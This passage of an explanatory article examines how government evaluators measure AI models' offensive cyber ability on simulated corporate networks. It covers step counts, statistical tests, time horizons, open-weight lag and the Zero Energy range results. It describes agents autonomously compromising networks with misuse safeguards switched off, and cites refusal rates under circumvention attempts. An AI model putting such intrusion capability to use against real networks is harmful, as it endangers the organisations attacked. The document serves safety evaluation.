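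Readers can also use the chart to compare how many tokens each model needs to reach a given step. In its July study, AISI found that GLM-5.2 needed slightly fewer tokens, on average, than the other models to reach step 7. It still ended well below Opus 4.6, so being efficient in the early steps doesn't mean that a model will get far.

### Did the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint improve?

The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and the first finished it in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test measures how likely a difference at least this large would be if the two checkpoints were equally good.

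Nine of the 20 runs finished. If which nine was pure chance, the probability that exactly three of them belonged to the first checkpoint and six to the newer one is

C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 25,200 / 167,960 ≈ 0.15,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Adding the more lopsided splits, such as two and seven, raises this to about 0.185. An equally large gap in favour of the first checkpoint would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided result is double that, p ≈ 0.37. Two equally good checkpoints would therefore produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

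Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to reliably detect even a large improvement, so this doesn't mean the checkpoints were equally good. If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (p < 0.05).

The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower. It finished 3 of 10 runs, while the first checkpoint never finished, and it became the first model to complete both ranges. AISI's April post doesn't say how many runs the first checkpoint attempted. The p-value for the difference would be 0.21 if there were ten and about 0.51 if there were only five.

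The two results are more convincing together because both favour the newer checkpoint. Assuming the earlier checkpoint had ten runs on Cooling Tower, 12 of the 40 runs across the two ranges finished, nine of them by the newer checkpoint. An exact test that keeps the ranges separate gives a combined p of about 0.07. AISI also describes the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger overall. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but we can't tell from these runs by how much. Step averages would help because they also count progress in unfinished runs, but AISI gives none for the newer checkpoint in its text.

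AISI concludes from this that large jumps in capability don't always require a new release, because a later version of the same model can change the estimate. One checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview has a completion rate of 30%, level with GPT-5.5's 3 of 10, while another has a rate of 60%, well ahead of it. A score therefore needs the checkpoint's date or version number as well as the model's name.

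### The same gain in steps can mean different things

The average score on The Last Ones rose by six steps from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3, and also by six from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. These gains aren't necessarily equivalent, because they cover different parts of the path. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

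Even if every step were equally hard, the same gain in average steps completed would reflect a bigger improvement near the end of the path. If an AI system has the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps, its average corresponds to a specific chance of failing at each one.

| Comparison | Gain in average steps | Chance of failing each step |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 | 6 | 7.8% to 4.2% |
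| Opus 4.6 to first Mythos Preview checkpoint | 6 | 4.7% to 2.4% |
| First Mythos Preview checkpoint to leading US models in July | 6.5 | 2.4% to 0.7% |

The failure rate falls by about half in the first two rows and by about 70% in the last, although the gain in steps is nearly the same. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these failure rates are only illustrations.

Average scores have a ceiling because the scale ends at 32 steps. A model that finishes nine of ten runs and stops at step 20 in the other averages 30.8 steps. A model that finishes every run averages 32, only 1.2 steps more, and no later model can score higher. A chart of averages will therefore level off as models approach 32, and a reader could mistake this for a slowdown in progress. The ceiling can also shrink the measured gap between leading and weaker models. Kimi K3 was 11.5 steps behind the leading US models in July,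 and the gap might have been larger on a longer path.

AISI expected this in April, when it warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they couldn't distinguish between the most capable models. A harder range can separate them again. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. But a jump from no successes to all successes doesn't show how much better the newer models are, because they may have finished the range easily or only barely.

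### Ranges and internet access change

In May, AISI said it was working on new ranges, improvements to existing ones, and active defences. Each change makes the tests more useful, but it can also make new scores incomparable with earlier ones. If AISI added defensive software to The Last Ones, a better model could score lower than its predecessor had on the original version.

Evaluators can compare scores across the two versions of a range by testing an older model on both. Suppose the older model averages 22 steps on the original range and 15 on the harder one, where a new model averages 21. Comparing 21 with the older model's original 22 would make the new model look one step worse, but on the harder range it is six steps better. This method only works if the older model is still available. Developers can change or withdraw closed models, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open-weight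 model can keep running it unchanged. GLM-5.2, which is open-weight, could therefore serve as a reference point for future versions of a range, even though it isn't among the strongest models.

The starting position can change too. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network. AISI will also fix the fault that gave models more access than it intended. Results on the new version will not be directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs or GPT-6 Astra's 11 in 11.

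Internet access may also differ between tests. In its April and May posts on Mythos Preview, AISI doesn't say whether the agents could go online. In July, agents had live internet access on two ranges, but AISI switched it off for Zero Energy. A later model tested offline might score lower than an earlier one tested online only because it lacked internet access.

### Two ranges are a small sample

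A model may happen to suit one network better than another. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint finished the 32-step range three times but never the 7-step one, so a reader's opinion of the model would depend heavily on which result they saw. More runs on the same two ranges wouldn't solve this problem.

If evaluators test a model on m ranges with n runs on each, the standard error of its completion rate across ranges of this type is roughly

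√(B²/m + W²/(mn)),

where B measures how much the model's true completion rate varies between ranges and W how much single runs vary within a range. More runs shrink only the second part.

Suppose B is 0.2 and W is 0.46, which is roughly the value of W for a model that finishes 30% of its runs. With two ranges and ten runs on each, the standard error is about 17 percentage points. With 100 runs on each, it is still 15 points. With 20 ranges and one run on each, it is 11 points, so 20 runs spread over 20 ranges would measure a model's general ability more precisely than 200 runs on two ranges. Evaluators don't have 20 expert-built ranges because each one takes a lot of work to build.

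### Why AISI gets its time horizons from CTF tasks

A step average is meaningful only for the range where evaluators measured it. To track progress across model generations, AISI uses time horizons, which are expressed in human working time. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's narrow suite.

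To estimate a horizon, evaluators need a model's success rates on tasks of many different lengths. A common approach is to fit an S-shaped curve to them. If t is the time a task takes a human and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, the curve can have the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes through 0.8.

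The Last Ones has a single length, about 20 hours, so the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's 60% completion rate gives only one point on the curve of completion rate against task length. Curves of very different shapes pass through that point.

| β | Length with 50% success | Length with 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 | 30 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 2 | 24 hours | 12 hours |

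The same result is compatible with an 80% horizon of under 3 hours or one of 12 hours. Cooling Tower would add a second point, but two points are only enough to fit a curve with two unknowns, not to check whether it is the right curve. In its May post, AISI says it did not use the ranges because there are few of them, and points to the large number of narrow tasks with human completion times.

The narrow suite also lets AISI estimate uncertainty better. AISI resamples its results 1,000 times, choosing both tasks and runs at random, and recalculates the horizon each time. The spread of these estimates reflects chance in both the choice of tasks and the runs. With only two ranges, this method would provide little information about how much the result depends on which ranges were chosen.

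In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. With any one model left out, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or part of a faster trend. AISI's calculation from METR's software tasks gives a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview included.

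Time horizons also have a ceiling. When a model fails almost no tasks, AISI can't see where its success rate begins to fall, so the upper end of the estimate becomes very uncertain. Mythos Preview, for example, completed all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap.

The set of tasks changes too. Digital Watch reports that AISI used 95 narrow tasks to test GPT-5.5. AISI later had 96, but it used 70 of them in its study of open-weight models so that it could compare new results with older ones. Using fewer tasks makes each estimate less precise, but it means that added tasks can't explain a difference between generations. AISI also checked that larger budgets and the full set of tasks led to the same matches between open and closed models.

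CAISI combines results from several benchmarks using an approach inspired by item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher would have a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1). This method can compare models that took partly different tests, but a model's score reflects only the skills its tests measured. Kimi K3's score came only from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, so CAISI gave it a wider confidence interval than the other models' scores.

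### How far behind are open-weight models?

Governments use comparisons between generations to estimate how soon anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed models. Developers can monitor the use of a closed model, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model, but they lose most of these options when they release the weights. AISI estimates the delay by finding an older closed model with a score similar to an open-weight model's and calculating the time between their release dates.

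GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, four months after that model's release. On the ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro also matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, five months after Opus 4.5's release. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best cyber models even when it was new.

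AISI's internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap on cyber tasks seems to have narrowed since then, although the later estimate is based on two models. For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had estimated the gap at 4 to 8 months, using external data. Help Net Security reports that in December 2026 the NCSC cited a gap of 4 to 6 months and concluded that open models with cyber abilities like GPT-6 Astra's would probably appear during 2027.

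That forecast assumes open models will match the latest jump as quickly as they matched earlier ones. AISI warned in July that its results couldn't be used to predict whether they would, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched only models from before the jump to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was a first test, and the delay it showed depends on the measure. Its average of 17 steps is closest to Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests a delay of about five months. It also finished the range once, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. The three-month figure understates the delay, because Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten. By July, the best US models averaged 28.5 steps, far more than Kimi K3.

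The gap also looks different on other skills. On ExploitBench, CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But Kimi K3 didn't run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, which is the most serious outcome the benchmark measures. The most capable models did this in 20 tasks on average. A single figure for the delay doesn't show these differences, and an attacker who already has a working exploit may not need this skill.

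### A checklist for comparing two scores

The table applies eight questions to Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6, the pair behind the five-month estimate.

| Question | Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Did both models attack the same version of the range? | Apparently. Both attacked the 32-step network, and neither AISI nor CAISI mentions a change to it. |
| Did they have the same token budget? | Yes, 100 million tokens per run. |
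| Did they have the same scaffold, instructions and internet access? | Unknown. |
| Did safeguards hold either model back? | Kimi K3's did not stop it. AISI reports no refusals by Opus 4.6. |
| Did the evaluators count steps in the same way? | Unclear. Opus 4.6 "completed" 16 steps on average, while Kimi K3 "reached" step 17. |
| Is the gap larger than chance would explain? | No. Each model made ten runs, and the averages are one step apart. |
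| Are both scores far from 0 and 32? | Yes. |
| Do other tests agree? | Indirectly. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, and Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. |

Kimi K3's one-step lead comes entirely from its single finished run. If that run counted as 32 steps, the other nine runs averaged about 15.3 steps, slightly less than Opus 4.6's average. A different scaffold could easily have changed either score by more than a step. The results support the claim that Kimi K3 roughly caught up with Opus 4.6 on this range within about five months, but not that it overtook it.

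## What do evaluators measure when models finish the range, or when it has no planned path?

When a model finishes nearly every run, evaluators can still measure how long each attack takes and what it costs. When a range has no planned path, there are no steps to count, so evaluators usually score each run as a success or a failure. AISI faced both problems with the Zero Energy range in late 2026, because it had planted no route through the network and two models solved the range in every completed run.

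### Why step counts stop working

Every finished run gets the maximum score, whether the agent took 5 hours or 50, so once models finish most of their runs, their scores differ only because of the rare failures. Suppose one model fails 10% of its runs and another fails 1%. If each model gets ten runs, the first still has a 35% chance of finishing all ten. Evaluators would need about 100 runs of each model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between their completion rates.

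Evaluators can't define a step count for a range without a planned path, because designers have to know the route to say how many steps it has and to write a check for each one. They could define general milestones in advance, such as obtaining a first password or gaining administrator rights on any host, but as in an attack tree, these have no meaningful total. An agent that has gained administrator rights on five hosts may be no closer to the objective than when it started.

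Guessing the route doesn't solve this. In Zero Energy, a fault in the range's router let agents reach the inside of the network without first taking over a host at its edge, though the designers could reasonably have expected them to need that host. If AISI had counted taking over the edge host as a step, an agent could have failed that step and still completed the attack.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

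Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. The NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which takes this detail from another outlet's summary.

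The company's network has three sections, one each for general business, systems management, and research. Each section is its own Active Directory forest, a self-contained installation of Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, so control of one doesn't automatically give an attacker control of another.

According to Help Net Security, the network's defences include a single sign-on system, which handles logins for many services in one place, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Its hosts also sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run endpoint protection software.

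The agent started on a Linux computer connected to the network, but it had no account there. AISI gave it the objective of obtaining the password hash of the main administrator account in the research section, and no hints. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that a computer stores instead of the password. In some Windows networks, an attacker can log in with the hash alone.

CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the agent had to submit the correct hash to pass. The hash works like the flag in a CTF task, as a single check for the whole attack. False successes are unlikely because an agent can't realistically guess a hash, and it couldn't look up a solution to a new, private range with the internet off. But an agent that doesn't submit the correct hash gets no credit for the steps it completed.

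AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Models had already exceeded AISI's forecasts several times that year, even though AISI kept revising them upwards.

### The results

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026. It also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

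| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time per success | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | None to measure |
| Median cost per success | $168 | $429 | None to measure |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

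OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off for all three models, so the public would not get the same results. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around these safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still leaves about one in twelve that it didn't refuse.

### How much does 12 out of 12 show?

The exact 95% confidence interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is about 74% to 100%, since 0.74¹² is about 2.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra might therefore fail up to one run in four, although a lower failure rate is more likely.

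For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the interval is 72% to 100%. If the interrupted run counted as a failure, the interval would be about 62% to 99.8%. Evaluators can fairly exclude a run that stopped for an unrelated reason, but this can introduce a small bias. Longer runs have more time to hit an infrastructure problem, so excluding interrupted runs tends to make a model look faster than it is.

The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, it and GPT-6.2 Astra would have had 3 failures in 15 combined runs. If the two models were equally good, the probability that all three failures came from GPT-5.6 Sol would be 1/455, or about 0.2%.

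These calculations apply only to Zero Energy as AISI ran it, including its faults. The most serious fault was in the router, and AISI's review had missed it. The fault let agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network, which gave them access to protected internal services and to the servers that manage accounts. AISI describes this as "assumed compromise", because the agents started out as if somebody had already broken in, though they still had no login credentials.

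The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from the edge of the network. But agents on The Last Ones, AISI's earlier range, also start with access, so the fault gave Zero Energy the same kind of starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

Some ordinary defences were missing too. AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the system, because it didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Attackers often move through Windows networks by collecting these secrets, so turning it off may have made the range easier. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

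Automated defences ran during the test, but nobody was there to respond to alerts. As a rough estimate from the median times, if a security team had shut the agent out after 12 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have finished at most half of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra fewer than half. The fastest run could have started in the evening and ended before staff arrived for work. Diario TI reports that Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, considers such attacks detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

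The network was also small and had no real users, cloud services or forgotten old systems. It's hard to say whether this made the test easier or harder than a real attack. A larger network gives an agent more to search, but old systems and careless users give it more ways in. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A better scaffold, a larger budget or human help could improve the models' results on this range. But the router fault and the lack of a security team made the attack easier, so the models could do worse against a well-defended company.

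The test does show that both Astra models, starting inside the network, could consistently find and complete an attack that nobody had prepared for them. The defences were also better than those in The Last Ones. Even allowing for the faults, this is a substantial advance on completing an average of 22 steps along a planted route.

### Time, tokens and cost

Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor GPT-6 Astra failed a completed run, so evaluators have to compare them by time and cost instead of completion rate. The newer model's median time was 64% shorter and its median cost was 61% lower. Later models can also improve on these measures, whereas no model can do better than 12 of 12.

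Time is the most useful measure for defenders because it shows how quickly they would have to respond. It is less useful for comparing models' skills. If OpenAI moved a model to faster servers, the model's median time would fall even though it was no better at hacking.

Working time can also differ greatly from the time an attacker has to wait. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs lasted at least 15.4 hours, and none took less than 5 hours 18 minutes, so together they took at least 124 hours. AISI tested for only four days, or 96 hours, so it must have run some attempts in parallel, as an attacker with several targets could.

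Token counts don't depend on server speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at most half of its runs would have finished under a cap of 50 million. Even a perfect completion rate therefore depends on the token budget. Token counts are an imperfect way to compare models because developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same transcript may contain more tokens for one model than for another.

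Cost measures every run in dollars, but it depends on the developer's prices. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At AISI's price of $85 for 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.85 per million. If OpenAI halved its prices, the cost of a successful attack would fall by half without any change in the model's abilities. That would matter to someone estimating how many criminals could afford an attack, but a researcher tracking the models' skill would need to correct for it.

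AISI's published costs are medians, which describe a typical run. An attacker planning many attacks would care more about the mean. Suppose five successful runs cost $50, $120, $168, $250 and $900. The median is $168, but the $900 run, in which the agent spent a long time on a bad idea, raises the mean to $298. Irregular's expected cost per success uses the mean, so readers can't compare it directly with AISI's $168.

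When some runs fail, typical times and costs can mislead even more. Consider two invented models with ten runs each:

| Time allowed | Model A's successes | Model B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 20 hours | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 40 hours | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The median time per success leaves out failed runs. Model B looks twice as fast as model A because its median success took less than 10 hours and A's took about 20. But B succeeded only in the runs where it quickly found a way through, and it failed the rest.

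Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the share of runs that had succeeded after each hour, or after each million tokens, as in the table. The table shows that B is the better choice for an attacker with 10 hours and A for one with 40. Evaluators can also use interrupted runs this way, because a run that stops after 30 hours without succeeding still counts as unsuccessful for those 30 hours.

### What a pass-or-fail score loses

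None of these measures says anything about GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores zero however close it came to the hash.

A pass-or-fail score can hide a lot of improvement until models are close to succeeding. For example, if an attack has five equally hard stages and an agent must pass all of them, an agent that passes four gets the same score as one that passes none.

| Chance of passing each stage | Chance of finishing | Chance that ten runs all fail |
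|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 98% |
| 50% | 3% | 73% |
| 70% | 17% | 16% |
| 90% | 59% | Less than 0.1% |

A model whose success rate at every stage rises from 30% to 50% has improved a great deal, but both versions would probably finish 0 of 10 runs. After two more improvements of similar size, the model finishes more than half its runs. On The Last Ones, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, so evaluators could see that it was already halfway along the path, although it never finished.

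Evaluators can recover some of this information by using many pass-or-fail tests of varying difficulty. OpenAI scores a set of separate range scenarios this way in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. A model that passes 6 of 15 scenarios gets 40%, with no credit for partial progress in the other nine. The result depends on which scenarios are in the set. Without results for each scenario, an average of 40% could mean either that the model always passes the same six or that it passes each of the 15 some of the time.

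Irregular's FrontierCyber, which also has no planted weaknesses, shows the benefit of having many targets. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, well below GPT-6 Astra's rates. On Zero Energy, Sol scored zero and Astra scored 100%, which makes Sol, the older model, look incapable of this kind of work, although FrontierCyber shows that it could already do some of it.

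A pass-or-fail score is better for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives two ways to reach its Critical cyber level. Zero Energy comes close to directly testing one of them, a new kind of attack on hardened targets, and a partial attack wouldn't meet the definition. Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also fits OpenAI's High rating for that model. But a single simulated network can't test the other way to reach Critical, which is to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many real, hardened critical systems.

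### Can evaluators add progress markers afterwards?

Evaluators can read the transcripts of successful runs, work out what each agent gained along the way, and use these gains as markers for scoring the failed runs. This could show how far GPT-5.6 Sol got.

Markers are hard to choose because successful agents may take different routes. Suppose one agent steals an employee's password, takes over a management server, and uses it to gain administrator rights in the research section. Another finds a flaw in an internal service and gains the same rights directly. Both then obtain the hash. If the evaluators make the management server a marker, the second agent doesn't reach that marker, even though its route was shorter.

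Evaluators could limit the markers to gains that all successful runs share, but these often come near the end. In this example, the only shared marker before the hash is administrator rights in the research section. A model that fails early would still score zero, so the markers would add little to the pass-or-fail result. Evaluators would learn more about weak models from early markers, but these are the most likely to belong to a single route.

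Hindsight can also bias the markers. An evaluator who knows how the successful attacks went may see the same action as progress in one transcript and as aimless searching in another. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing the markers from half of the successful runs and checking that they also fit the other half. They should then finalize the list before scoring the failed runs, and the scorers should not know which model produced each transcript.

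These transcripts are long, so evaluators need software to help read them. AISI has released two open-source tools for this, Inspect Scout and Transect. Transect helps evaluators follow what an agent did, decide which parts to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript. Such tools make markers easier to find, but people still have to judge whether a gain brought the agent closer to the objective.

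Evaluators could also measure progress without markers by letting a stronger model continue a failed run. They would save the network as GPT-5.6 Sol left it, along with the model's notes and any passwords it had found, and start GPT-6.2 Astra from there. If GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours from the beginning but only 4 from the saved state, GPT-5.6 Sol must have done much of the work. This method would count progress along any useful route, including one that no successful agent had taken. It would be expensive, because times vary so much between runs that each saved state would need several continuations.

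In the Astra runs, AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, drawing on areas such as cryptography and operating system internals. AISI says none of its earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour, and takes it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving.

This shows something about how the models succeeded that a completion rate could not. But it is weaker evidence of a change in the models than it may seem, because the earlier ranges had planted routes that agents could follow to the end without original research. An older model might have shown some of the same behaviour on Zero Energy, and the obvious place to check is GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs.
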